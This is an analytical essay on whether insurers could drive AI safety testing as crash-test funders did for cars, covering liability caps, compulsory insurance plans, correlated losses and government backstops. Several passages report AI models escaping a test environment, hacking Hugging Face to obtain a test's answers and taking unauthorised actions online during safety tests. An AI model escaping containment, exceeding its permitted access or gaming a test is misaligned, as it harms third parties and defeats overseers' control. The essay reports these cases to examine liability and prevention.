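A government can force developers to give testers access to their models, and it has reason to care about harms that nobody insures. But no official loses money when a test misses something, and agencies struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. Even if the government funded testing, an insurers' institute might still be useful, since IIHS improved cars that the government was already rating.

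Among these funders, only insurers pay directly when a test is too lenient. That is the best argument for involving them, but it applies only to losses their policies cover. Car insurers pay something towards most crashes, so they want roughly what drivers want. If AI insurers exclude catastrophes or cap payments at a small part of the damage, they will have little reason to fund research on the harms that Trout thinks most need their attention.

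## Do the costs of AI harm reach insurers?

Car insurers fund crash tests because they pay for crashes, and the law ensures that they do. Massachusetts made drivers buy liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A driver's liability policy pays the people the driver hits, who have no contract with the driver or the insurer.

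AI developers and the companies that use their models face no comparable requirement. A liability insurer bears the cost of a harm only if the law holds some company responsible and that company has a policy that covers the harm. When both are true, insurers usually pay. Trout cites an estimate that insurers make 90 percent of all payments to people compensated for injuries.

### From the developer to the patient

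An AI loss often involves at least two companies. A developer makes a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many companies build products, and a deployer uses the model in its own business. Suppose a clinic pays a developer $200,000 a year for a model that answers patients' questions, and one wrong answer causes a patient $5 million of harm. The patient will probably sue the clinic. If the clinic's liability policy covers the claim, the insurer pays up to the policy limit.

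The clinic or its insurer may then try to recover the money from the developer, but the contract will probably stop them. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which here is $200,000, or 4 percent of the loss. CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms, and that these contracts typically include no promise about how well the model will perform.

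OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception for intellectual property, promising to protect business customers against infringement claims. They make no such promise for injuries, deaths, discrimination, defamation or cyberattacks, which are closer to what a safety test would measure. Even large companies accept these terms, because only a handful of developers sell the most capable models. Developers can reasonably argue that they can hardly take on their customers' liability when they cannot estimate their own. But the terms leave the cost with deployers, who can't inspect the model or fix it.

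Car insurance is similar in this respect. Drivers cannot redesign their cars, so their insurers put pressure on the carmakers. If deployers' insurers paid for AI losses, they would have the same reason to test foundation models jointly.

Insurers already pay some of the costs of AI harm. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing business policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false answers. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour. But Trout and colleagues found that most of the risk from AI agents falls under what the industry calls silent cover, meaning policies that may pay for AI losses only because they don't mention AI. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk won't charge for it or try to reduce it. Many insurers that have noticed are now adding exclusions, which would leave the clinic to bear its own loss, or the patient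 to bear it if the clinic can't pay.

### Who is legally responsible?

The patient never signed the developer's contract, so the cap should not stop the patient from suing the developer directly. Showing that the developer broke a legal duty is harder.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found in December 2025 that British law mostly treats AI systems as services or digital content. Strict liability for defective products therefore mostly doesn't apply. Someone injured by an AI system must usually prove negligence, and the industry has no settled standard of care yet.

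In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on compensating people harmed by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A separate reform in 2024 extended the EU's product liability rules to software and AI. CSIS expects this reform to have little effect before the end of the decade, because the original 1985 rules led to few cases and even fewer successful claims.

OpenAI faces lawsuits in eight US states over alleged harms that include dangerous medical advice (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Until courts decide more of these cases, neither developers nor insurers can say with much confidence what developers owe for such harms.

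Some harms will probably never reach an insurer, however the courts rule. An insurer has nothing to pay when nobody is liable, and Trout accepts that insurance works poorly for harms that are spread thinly over many people or have no identifiable culprit.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, disclosed that an intruder had spent about four days inside its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in a closed environment and with their safeguards switched off. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. According to CSIS, they did not touch customer data. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama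 AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The case resembles Trout's example of a model that escapes during testing, though the damage was far smaller. In August, Meta disclosed a similar case, in which one of its models hacked an outside company during a test.

Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no cap limited what it could claim, but OpenAI had not promised it anything either. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). He instead asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power to strengthen the wider AI community's defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when CSIS published its report, and no payment to Hugging Face by OpenAI or its insurers has become public since.

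On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) asked a California court to bar OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. LASST said it had needed to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST does not seek damages and that Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

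LASST relies partly on AB 316, a California law that prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. LASST must still show that OpenAI broke the law. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the case tests who is responsible when an agent breaks through its guardrails and does real harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for problems other developers share, and that it had made an extensive effort to understand and fix them.

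Neither lawsuit would compensate Hugging Face, which seems to have borne the cost itself. An insurer might pay some of OpenAI's legal fees, but LASST asks for no damages that an insurer could cover, and any penalties California won would not go to Hugging Face. Haran Segram, a finance professor at New York University whom CSIS quotes, wrote that this kind of liability "sits on nobody's books".

OpenAI has nevertheless faced some pressure, including bad publicity and questions from state attorneys general. In August, with that pressure already present, it said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. Alabama opened an investigation the following week. Nothing in the public record suggests that an insurer demanded better containment before the test or raised OpenAI's premium after it.

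### What the developers insure

OpenAI has bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that CSIS cites. That is small next to the claims that leading developers face. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover. It is paying from its own funds and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says insurers do not yet have enough capacity for companies like these.

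OpenAI may also be unable to collect the full $300 million after one accident. Trout explains that policies usually have a smaller limit for each underlying error, however many people sue over it. If that limit is $5 million and a single error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

The copyright settlement is evidence that developers can face bills larger than their insurance coverage, but not that insurers would reduce such bills by testing for safety. The lawsuit was about the use of other people's work, so a model that had passed every safety test could have led to it too.

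OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked into setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. The parent puts money into the captive, pays it premiums and claims on it after a loss. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. Captives can have tax and regulatory advantages. They can also pass some of their risk to ordinary reinsurers, who then have a stake in the parent's safety, but the parent still pays for any losses that aren't reinsured.

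Self-insurance isn't necessarily bad for safety if the company is rich, since it still has to pay for the harm it does. But a captive insurer that covers only its parent company doesn't bring in an outsider to judge the developer's precautions or compare them with a rival's. It also has no reason to pool its claims data. If every leading developer insured itself this way, no group of insurers would have much reason to fund a testing institute for their models.

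### Why a company with little to lose spends too little

A company has less incentive to prevent accidents if it is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer has assets of $1 billion and a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. A better containment system would halve that chance and cost $20 million a year. The system would prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year, but it would save the developer only $5 million, because the developer can't lose more than its assets.

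For society, the system is well worth its $20 million cost because it reduces the expected harm by half a percent of $10 billion, or $50 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so its own expected saving is half a percent of that, or $5 million. A company that cared only about money would not spend $20 million to save $5 million.

Now suppose the law makes the developer insure against the full $10 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $100 million a year without the containment system and $50 million with it. The developer would buy the system, because spending $20 million would save it $50 million in premiums. This works only if an insurer can tell whether the system halves the risk and is willing to sell such a large policy.

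Some evidence supports the theory. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies took more risks when they could escape the cost through bankruptcy. He also cites a 2019 study of drilling by Judson Boomhower, which found that an insurance requirement improved outcomes. In principle, a company close to bankruptcy could also spend too much on prevention, since the money might otherwise go to its victims. Trout thinks this matters little when an accident is very unlikely.

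The example fits a small developer better than Alphabet or Microsoft, which could pay for such an accident themselves. A government could also make developers hold more cash to cover accidents. But Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in reserve. This is a guess about two people, but it explains why Trout wants both more money set aside and an outside insurer that can inspect developers and set conditions.

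### Two versions of compulsory insurance

Weil and Trout would both make frontier developers buy liability insurance, but they disagree about which harms it should cover.

| | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Frontier developers | Only the few developers at the very frontier |
| Which harms | Those that private insurers can afford to cover | Named catastrophes, including kinds that insurers usually exclude |
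| How much cover | A minimum that the government sets for different circumstances | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Insurers that meet ordinary solvency and conduct rules | Insurers with a high financial rating, ideally one mutual; no pure captives |

Weil wants annual policies that cover a developer's whole operation. Insurers would base premiums on what they can observe before an accident, such as the computing power used to train a model, its results in safety evaluations and how widely customers use it. A developer whose systems were hard to assess would pay more. For harms too large for insurers to bear, Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of one developer's catastrophe, with a government backstop above that.

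Trout warns against a broad insurance requirement with low limits, say $100 million. Insurers would compete to sell such policies and then wait to learn about the risk from claims, while the largest developers would cover themselves through captives. Under the narrower plan, a developer could not use a pure captive, which insures only its parent. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage much beyond $500 million.

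Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If they refused, the government could make ordinary insurers cover them together through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that no insurer wants to cover alone. Trout expects such a pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents.

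The Hugging Face breach would probably have mattered more under Weil's plan. An insurer covering OpenAI's ordinary liabilities could have faced a claim from Hugging Face, so it would have had a reason to ask about containment before the test. A policy covering only catastrophes would probably have paid nothing, though a good insurer would have treated the breach as a warning. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that could have happened. But a court can't award them unless somebody sues for damages, which Hugging Face chose not to do.

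Trout has the better answer on captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Weil's essay doesn't rule them out, and if the law allowed them, a company as rich as Google could meet the insurance requirement by insuring itself. The developer would then own the insurer that is supposed to judge its safety, which is worse than hiring an outside one.

But even $2 billion of cover may be too little. In the earlier example, a $2 billion policy would put $3 billion at stake, counting the developer's own assets. The containment system would then save the insurer and the developer a combined $15 million a year, less than its $20 million cost. They would break even only if $4 billion were at stake. A $2 billion requirement would therefore encourage cheap precautions but not every precaution worth having.

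Neither plan closely follows car insurance, because both require the maker to insure. A closer match would require deployers to insure, as drivers must. Trout argues that insurers would spread their efforts too thinly over so many customers, and adds that most scholars think developers can prevent harm more cheaply than users can. Both points are sound, but they were also true of drivers and carmakers, and car insurers overcame both problems by testing jointly.

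### Cost, lobbying and public rules

The most obvious objection to compulsory insurance is its price. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year, more than IIHS receives from all its members in five years. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, so the leading developers could afford this. Smaller developers might not be able to, and Trout suggests that if the requirement extended to them, it could grow with a company's activity.

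Weil is less worried, arguing that if a developer can't afford the premium for a risky project, insurance is working as it should by steering the developer away from it. That is right if the premium reflects only the danger, but in the first years it would also reflect how little the insurer knows. Weil replies that developers could lower the premium by being more open, but they can't disclose what nobody yet knows how to measure.

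A second worry is that insurers would protect their profits by lobbying for weaker liability laws. Trout answers that courts often award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from the insurance lobby. This evidence is reassuring about ordinary insurers, who also lobbied for airbags. But a mutual owned by the AI developers would have a stronger motive to lobby, because its owners would gain from weaker liability both as insurers and as defendants. Of the two arrangements Trout proposes, the joint underwriting association looks safer on this point, even if it would do less to prevent accidents.

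Insurance might also crowd out public rules. Legislators could treat the problem as solved, and the government might never develop its own knowledge of AI. CSIS adds that insurers don't answer to voters and have no duty to weigh the public interest against their own losses, though it thinks legislation has often been too slow to be a real alternative. Trout concedes the concern is warranted but argues that private and public regulation can support each other. Insurers can try out a standard before the government requires it, and they may work harder if they expect the government to step in when they fail.

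The history of car safety mostly supports Trout here, but federal car regulators had their own tests and crash records, and AI regulators would start with much less. Weil sees an advantage in letting the government supervise insurers without judging which models are safe, but a government that did so would have little reason to learn which ones are. Attaching insurance to the FRONTIER Act, as Weil suggests, would reduce this danger, because verifiers would still have to report their findings to federal overseers.

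## Are AI losses too correlated or too large to insure?

Car insurers can cover millions of drivers because one driver's crash rarely causes another's. Some events, such as hailstorms, can damage thousands of cars at once, but hail damage is local and fairly cheap to repair. AI could be harder to insure because thousands of companies rely on the same few models, and because the worst accidents could cost more than any private insurer could pay.

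### What correlation does to a pool

Losses are correlated when they tend to strike many customers together because they share a cause. Suppose an insurer sells n identical policies. Let σ be the standard deviation of the losses on one policy, which measures how far they typically stray from their average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two policies, which is 0 if their losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The standard deviation of the insurer's total losses is then

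σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

The formula comes from adding up variances, which are squared standard deviations. Each of the n policies adds σ², and its correlation with each of the other n − 1 policies adds another ρσ². The total is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², and its square root is the formula above.

If ρ is zero, the standard deviation of total losses is σ√n. Expected losses grow in proportion to the number of policies, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so a larger insurer can predict its costs with a smaller percentage error.

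For example, an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss, has expected losses of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, and an insurer with $130 million available would very rarely run short. If the correlation between any two policies' losses is 0.05, the standard deviation is about $223 million, more than twice the expected losses.

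In this example, even a correlation of 0.05 means that when one customer has a loss, the chance that another has one in the same year rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. Selling more policies would do little to make total losses more predictable, because the standard deviation would stay above 220 percent of expected losses however many the insurer sold. If the policies were independent, selling a million would reduce it from 10 percent to 1 percent.

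### One failure and 3,000 claims

AI losses might look independent for years and then hit many customers at once. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 customers rely on one foundation model, and each year that model has a 1 percent chance of failing in a way that costs each of them $1 million on top of their ordinary losses.

The failure would cost $3 billion, so a 1 percent chance of it adds only $30 million to expected losses. But the insurer also needs capital for bad years, which the table calculates using the European 1-in-200-year standard. The table assumes investors want a 10 percent annual return on their capital, and it leaves out the insurer's running costs.

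| | No shared failure | 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $100 million | $130 million |
| Losses in a 1-in-200 year | About $126 million | About $3.1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected losses | About $26 million | About $3 billion |
| Break-even price of each policy | About $10,300 | About $43,000 |

Expected losses rise by less than a third, but the price quadruples. Most of the new price pays for capital that sits unused in 99 years out of 100.

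The result also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of the shared failure were 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 100, it would fall outside the 1-in-200 standard, so the insurer could meet the standard with little extra capital and still go bankrupt if the shared failure happened.

Insurers usually deal with local disasters by buying reinsurance. A reinsurer can cover hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan because they don't happen together. But if it covers 20 insurers whose customers all use the same AI model, one failure of that model could bring claims from all 20. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the danger that one event triggers claims on many policies.

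### How concentrated is AI?

The example's figure of 3,000 customers is realistic. Trout and colleagues report that three foundation model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, an average of about 27 percent each. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways one model's failure could affect many insurers. An update could make the model give wrong answers to one kind of question, someone could find a security flaw in the systems that run it, or a regulator could order the provider to withdraw it. Insurers can measure a hurricane by its wind speed, but they have no comparable scale for a model failure. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, existing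 kinds of policy and exclusions, and found no public product that covers one model's failure across many insurers.

The customers of one AI provider are unlikely to all suffer a large loss at the same time. A fault in a model's medical answers would harm clinics but probably not law firms, and some customers check the model's work or keep a second provider ready. An insurer still has to allow for bad cases that are much less extreme than every customer suffering a large loss at once.

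Companies that don't use AI could also suffer correlated losses if criminals use it. CSIS cites an analysis by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which found that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to roughly 10 hours in 2026. Cyber insurers have generally assumed that sophisticated attacks are expensive, which limits how many companies a gang can attack. If AI makes such attacks cheap, one gang could hit thousands of companies before they install a fix.

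The concentration that makes foundation models hard to insure would also make the IIHS approach easier to copy. Insurers would have only a few companies to press, as with carmakers. Three providers are behind most AI deployments, so a joint testing body could cover much of the market by testing a few models, and each fault it found could prevent losses for thousands of policyholders.

But insurers may not get this benefit. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude accumulation risks they can't yet insure, such as failures at model providers. Excluding these risks is a sensible way to stay solvent, but it would remove much of the financial reason to test the models. If insurers still funded the research body that the same report proposes, they would do so mainly in the hope of selling the cover later.

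### The CrowdStrike outage

The best recent example of a shared failure comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, reports that CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 organisations as customers, including almost 60 percent of the Fortune 500. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights.

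Insurers lost relatively little from the CrowdStrike outage. Guy Carpenter estimated insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, and the risk modelling company CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. CyberCube thought the outage could be the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, but the loss was only about 3 to 10 percent of a year's premiums. In Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*, people in the industry called the financial impact negligible and the outage a "close call".

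The cost was low partly because CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour and nobody had stolen or encrypted any data. Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected less than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance. Cyber policies also typically don't pay for the first 4 to 12 hours of an interruption, and many companies had a chance to recover before coverage began.

Companies bore most of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage themselves. According to Artemis' *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn*, the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and Parametrix, a specialist in insuring cloud outages, expected cyber policies to cover only 10 to 20 percent of it. This is reassuring about insurers' ability to survive a shared failure but less encouraging for safety, because an insurer that pays a tenth of the loss has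 little reason to check how a software company tests its updates.

An AI failure could last longer than a computer crash, which everyone notices. A model might get drug doses slightly wrong for months before anyone caught it, and a waiting period of a few hours would do nothing to limit the resulting liability claims.

Leung and colleagues say their argument about concentration would fail if a model provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage came close to doing that for ordinary software. It suggests that insurers can handle a shared failure if it is short and accidental and their policies limit what they owe. Guy Carpenter put the insurable loss from a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system at $600 million to $2 billion, which the industry could also survive. The firm was more concerned about several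 medium-sized events in one year. It counted five since May 2023 and estimated that together they could cost more than 10 percent of annual premiums.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the insurance industry's international think tank, the Geneva Association, applies them to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The report rates each criterion green, yellow or red. Red means that the risk violates the requirements of traditional insurance.

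| Criterion | What insurers need | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible loss (red) | They can afford the worst loss | Faulty code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss (red) | A typical loss is moderate | Misinformation or regulatory fines could be very costly |
| Information asymmetry (red) | Customers don't know far more than they do | They struggle to check how customers manage AI |
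| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | It is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to learn from | Records are still limited |
| Premiums | Premiums cover costs and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small companies |
| Coverage limits | They can offer enough cover to be useful | They hesitate to offer high limits |
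| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may conflict with them |
| Law | The law permits the cover and makes liability clear | Rules on copyright, liability and AI are still changing |

Secondary accounts differ on which criteria fail. One list in the CSIS report matches the table, but another replaces average loss with loss frequency. Jia and colleagues single out maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry, and they expect losses to be frequent enough in the medium term. They call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

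The red rating for average loss is the least convincing of the three. CSIS supports it with losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case about Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It also cites the $25 million that the engineering company Arup lost to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate its executives. An insurer would price a customer service error, a dispute over training data and a theft separately, so the average across all three matters little.

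Leung and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each threat separately. They condense Berliner's list to six criteria. One of these, whether losses are independent, has no row of its own in the table above. They judge that losses from a model's false answers meet all six criteria. Losses from the failure of a widely used model don't meet three of them, because the losses are not independent, nothing limits their total, and few customers would pay a premium that covered the worst case.

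The same kind of mistake can cause an isolated loss or a correlated one. If a clinic's chatbot misreads one patient's question, the clinic's insurer has an ordinary claim, but if an update makes the underlying model misread that question at every clinic, many insurers face claims from the same failure. Whether AI is insurable therefore depends on the type of loss and how many customers suffer it together.

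### Who could pay for which losses?

AI losses can be divided into three layers. The lowest contains ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot's false promise to a customer. These are limited in size and mostly independent, so insurers can pool them much as they pool losses from car crashes.

Private capital could bear some larger catastrophes if insurers organised to provide it. Specialist AI policies currently stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer large companies cover in the billions by 2030, but only if they first develop shared databases, research and standards. That date is probably optimistic, since many of the authors have a stake in AI insurance.

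The top layer contains losses that no insurer could pay. Weil compares the worst AI catastrophes to COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. That is about 1,000 times what all the world's cyber insurers collect in annual premiums. A loss of this size would bankrupt both the developer and its insurer, so neither has a financial reason to treat it differently from a loss a hundredth as large.

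Insurers can also make a catastrophe worse by withdrawing cover afterwards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they stopped covering terrorism, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it started a downturn and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

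### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

The mutual that Trout favours would pool little risk, because only a few AI developers would belong to it. If five developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of an equally large loss, the standard deviation of the mutual's total losses would be more than four times the expected amount. The mutual would need a lot of outside capital or reinsurance, and would be useful mostly for inspecting its members. A mutual of several hundred hospitals could pool ordinary AI losses much better, although a failure in a model they all used could still cause losses at many of them at once.

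Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead of insurers. A fund holds the money safely and pays the investors interest. If the catastrophe happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims; otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. Some bonds pay out based on a measurement, such as an earthquake's magnitude, so nobody has to wait for the claims.

Nobody has agreed on such a measurement for AI. Leung and colleagues consider using a provider's outage, the withdrawal of a model, or total claims above some threshold. A bond tied to outages might pay after a long outage that caused few insured losses, but not after a subtle error that caused enormous ones. AI bonds might also appeal less to investors, who like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. A serious AI failure probably would, so anyone who owned both technology shares and an AI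 catastrophe bond could lose on both.

Leung and colleagues expect simpler arrangements to spread first, such as providers promising to cover some of their customers' losses and customers using more than one provider. Using a second provider is especially attractive because it makes losses less correlated, but it works only if the customer can switch and the two models don't share the same weakness.

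### Backstops for terrorism and nuclear accidents

A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. Britain created one for terrorism in 1993, after Provisional IRA bombs badly damaged the City of London and reinsurers stopped covering such attacks. The government helped set up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism losses. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 2001 attacks. Under that law, the federal government shares the cost of large terrorism losses, up to a total of $100 billion a year.

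The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did something similar for nuclear power. According to CSIS, insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the electricity companies could pay. Under the act, insurers formed pools to share the risk, even though no commercial reactor had yet melted down. An operator's private insurance pays first. After a large accident, the act can also require payments from the operators of all licensed reactors, which Weil calls retrospective assessments. Congress has repeatedly renewed the act, most recently until 2065.

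Weil suggests a similar rule for AI developers. If five developers each owed up to $2 billion for a rival's catastrophe, the other four could add up to $8 billion to what the responsible company and its insurer could pay victims. Each developer would also have a reason to care how safely the others worked. That pressure helped in the nuclear industry, where electricity companies mostly served separate regions and could share what they learned. But AI developers compete for the same customers and keep many of their methods secret. They might also struggle to pay if the catastrophe made investors flee the whole industry.

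CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI now but introduce it in stages. It would cover only catastrophes that the government certified, and only after the insurance industry had paid a set amount. Leung and colleagues think a backstop will come last, because no AI catastrophe has yet forced politicians to act.

A backstop could reduce safety because it removes part of the reason to prevent the largest losses. If taxpayers paid everything above $10 billion, neither the developer nor its insurer would save anything by turning a $50 billion accident into a $20 billion one. They would still want to avoid the accident, since they would pay the first $10 billion. The government could charge for the backstop, and charge less for developers that passed independent tests.

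Even without a backstop, a government might rescue a bankrupt developer or compensate its victims, and companies that expect this have less reason to be careful. Trout calls this "charity hazard". A backstop with a price and conditions may therefore be better for safety than an unspoken expectation of rescue.

### Why reactors are an imperfect analogy

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed insurance for AI developers modelled on the nuclear scheme. CSIS takes the idea seriously but points out that reactors are much simpler to insure. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, run by a small number of companies under one federal regulator. An accident happens at one site, and the reactor's owner is known. Foundation models are used by tens of thousands of companies, which have no common regulator, in millions of business processes, and one defect could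 cause losses across all of them.

This objection is strong against a nuclear-style scheme for companies that use AI, but weaker against one for companies that develop it. Only a few developers build the most capable models, and a government could identify them as easily as it identifies nuclear operators. Some of the accidents that worry Trout and Weil, such as a model escaping during a test, would also start at a single developer.

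Even so, it may be hard to prove which developer is responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach, but a less open company might not have. Developers also lose control of models whose weights they publish, since anyone can copy and change them, whereas a nuclear operator keeps control of its reactor.

### Do the same precautions prevent the worst losses?

Weil replies that precautions against ordinary losses also prevent some catastrophes. If so, insurers could help prevent some catastrophes they can't pay for, because the precautions they demand to limit their own losses would also protect everyone else.

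The argument is strongest for containment, because small failures are already common. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer could learn from incidents like these and require better containment long before an escape caused a disaster. Its inspectors would also be useful to a government worried about larger risks.

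But an insurer will pay no more for a precaution than it saves in claims. Suppose better containment costs $10 million a year and halves two risks. One is a 2 percent yearly chance of a $100 million accident that insurance covers, and the other is a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe that nobody insures. The precaution saves the insurer an expected $1 million a year and everyone else $50 million. It is clearly worth buying, but the insurer could offer a discount of only about $1 million, which would not persuade a developer to spend $10 million. Weil's argument therefore works for cheap precautions but not for many expensive ones that would also be worth having.

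Car safety also shows that only some precautions against small losses help prevent severe ones. Automatic braking can prevent both minor and fatal crashes. A bumper that survives a knock in a car park saves insurers money on repairs but does little for people in a serious crash. Similarly, an insurer might get a company to stop its chatbot from promising refunds without making the underlying model any harder to steal.

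Some extreme risks may also produce no smaller losses before a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues list biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI among the dangers that need special institutions. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon might cause no insurance claims until somebody succeeds. Insurers would then have no earlier losses to learn from and no smaller claims to reduce through prevention, so developers or governments would have to fund it.

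## Can AI risk be priced without a loss history?

Car insurers can usually estimate how often a new model will crash from claims on millions of similar cars. An AI insurer has few claims, and they come from different systems doing different jobs. It can still set a price, but it may not be able to tell careful customers from careless ones. If it can't, its premiums won't reward care and so won't do much for safety.

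### What claims tell an insurer

To set a basic price, an insurer multiplies how often customers claim by how much the average claim costs. Car insurers estimate both numbers from past claims, including those that HLDI pools.

A year without claims is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose an insurer covers 300 companies' AI systems for a year and nobody claims. If each company independently had a 1 percent chance of a claim, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of a year with none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at 95 percent confidence, the insurer can't rule out a claim rate of about 1 percent a year. If a typical claim cost $1 million, the expected annual loss on each policy could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $10,000.

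If all 300 companies use the same foundation model, the insurer has observed that model for only one year. The same calculation then can't rule out a yearly chance of a shared failure as high as 95 percent. Nobody thinks the chance is that high, but that judgment comes from knowledge of the technology rather than from the lack of claims.

Actuaries, who calculate insurers' prices, have a classical rule for when to trust a claims record completely. They want the observed number of claims to fall within 5 percent of its true average nine times in ten. If an insurer expects n independent claims, the standard deviation is about √n, and nine results in ten fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The rule therefore requires

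1.645√n ≤ 0.05n, or n ≥ (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

A car insurer with a million drivers, 5 percent of whom file a claim each year, would reach 1,082 claims in about eight days. An AI insurer with 1,000 customers and an annual claim rate of 1 percent would need 108 years to collect as many.

Insurers also use smaller records. Under the same rule, they give n claims a weight of √(n ÷ 1,082) and the remaining weight to another estimate, such as an expert's. If 1,000 AI policies produced 30 claims in a year, the observed rate of 3 percent would get a weight of only 17 percent. Combining it with an expert's guess of 1 percent would give an estimate of 1.3 percent, and for years the price would depend mostly on the expert's guess.

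The 1,082 claims are also enough only to estimate how often claims happen. Insurers need more claims to estimate the total cost when some claims are much larger than others. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times the average claim, they need ten times as many, or about 10,800.

### What the public record contains

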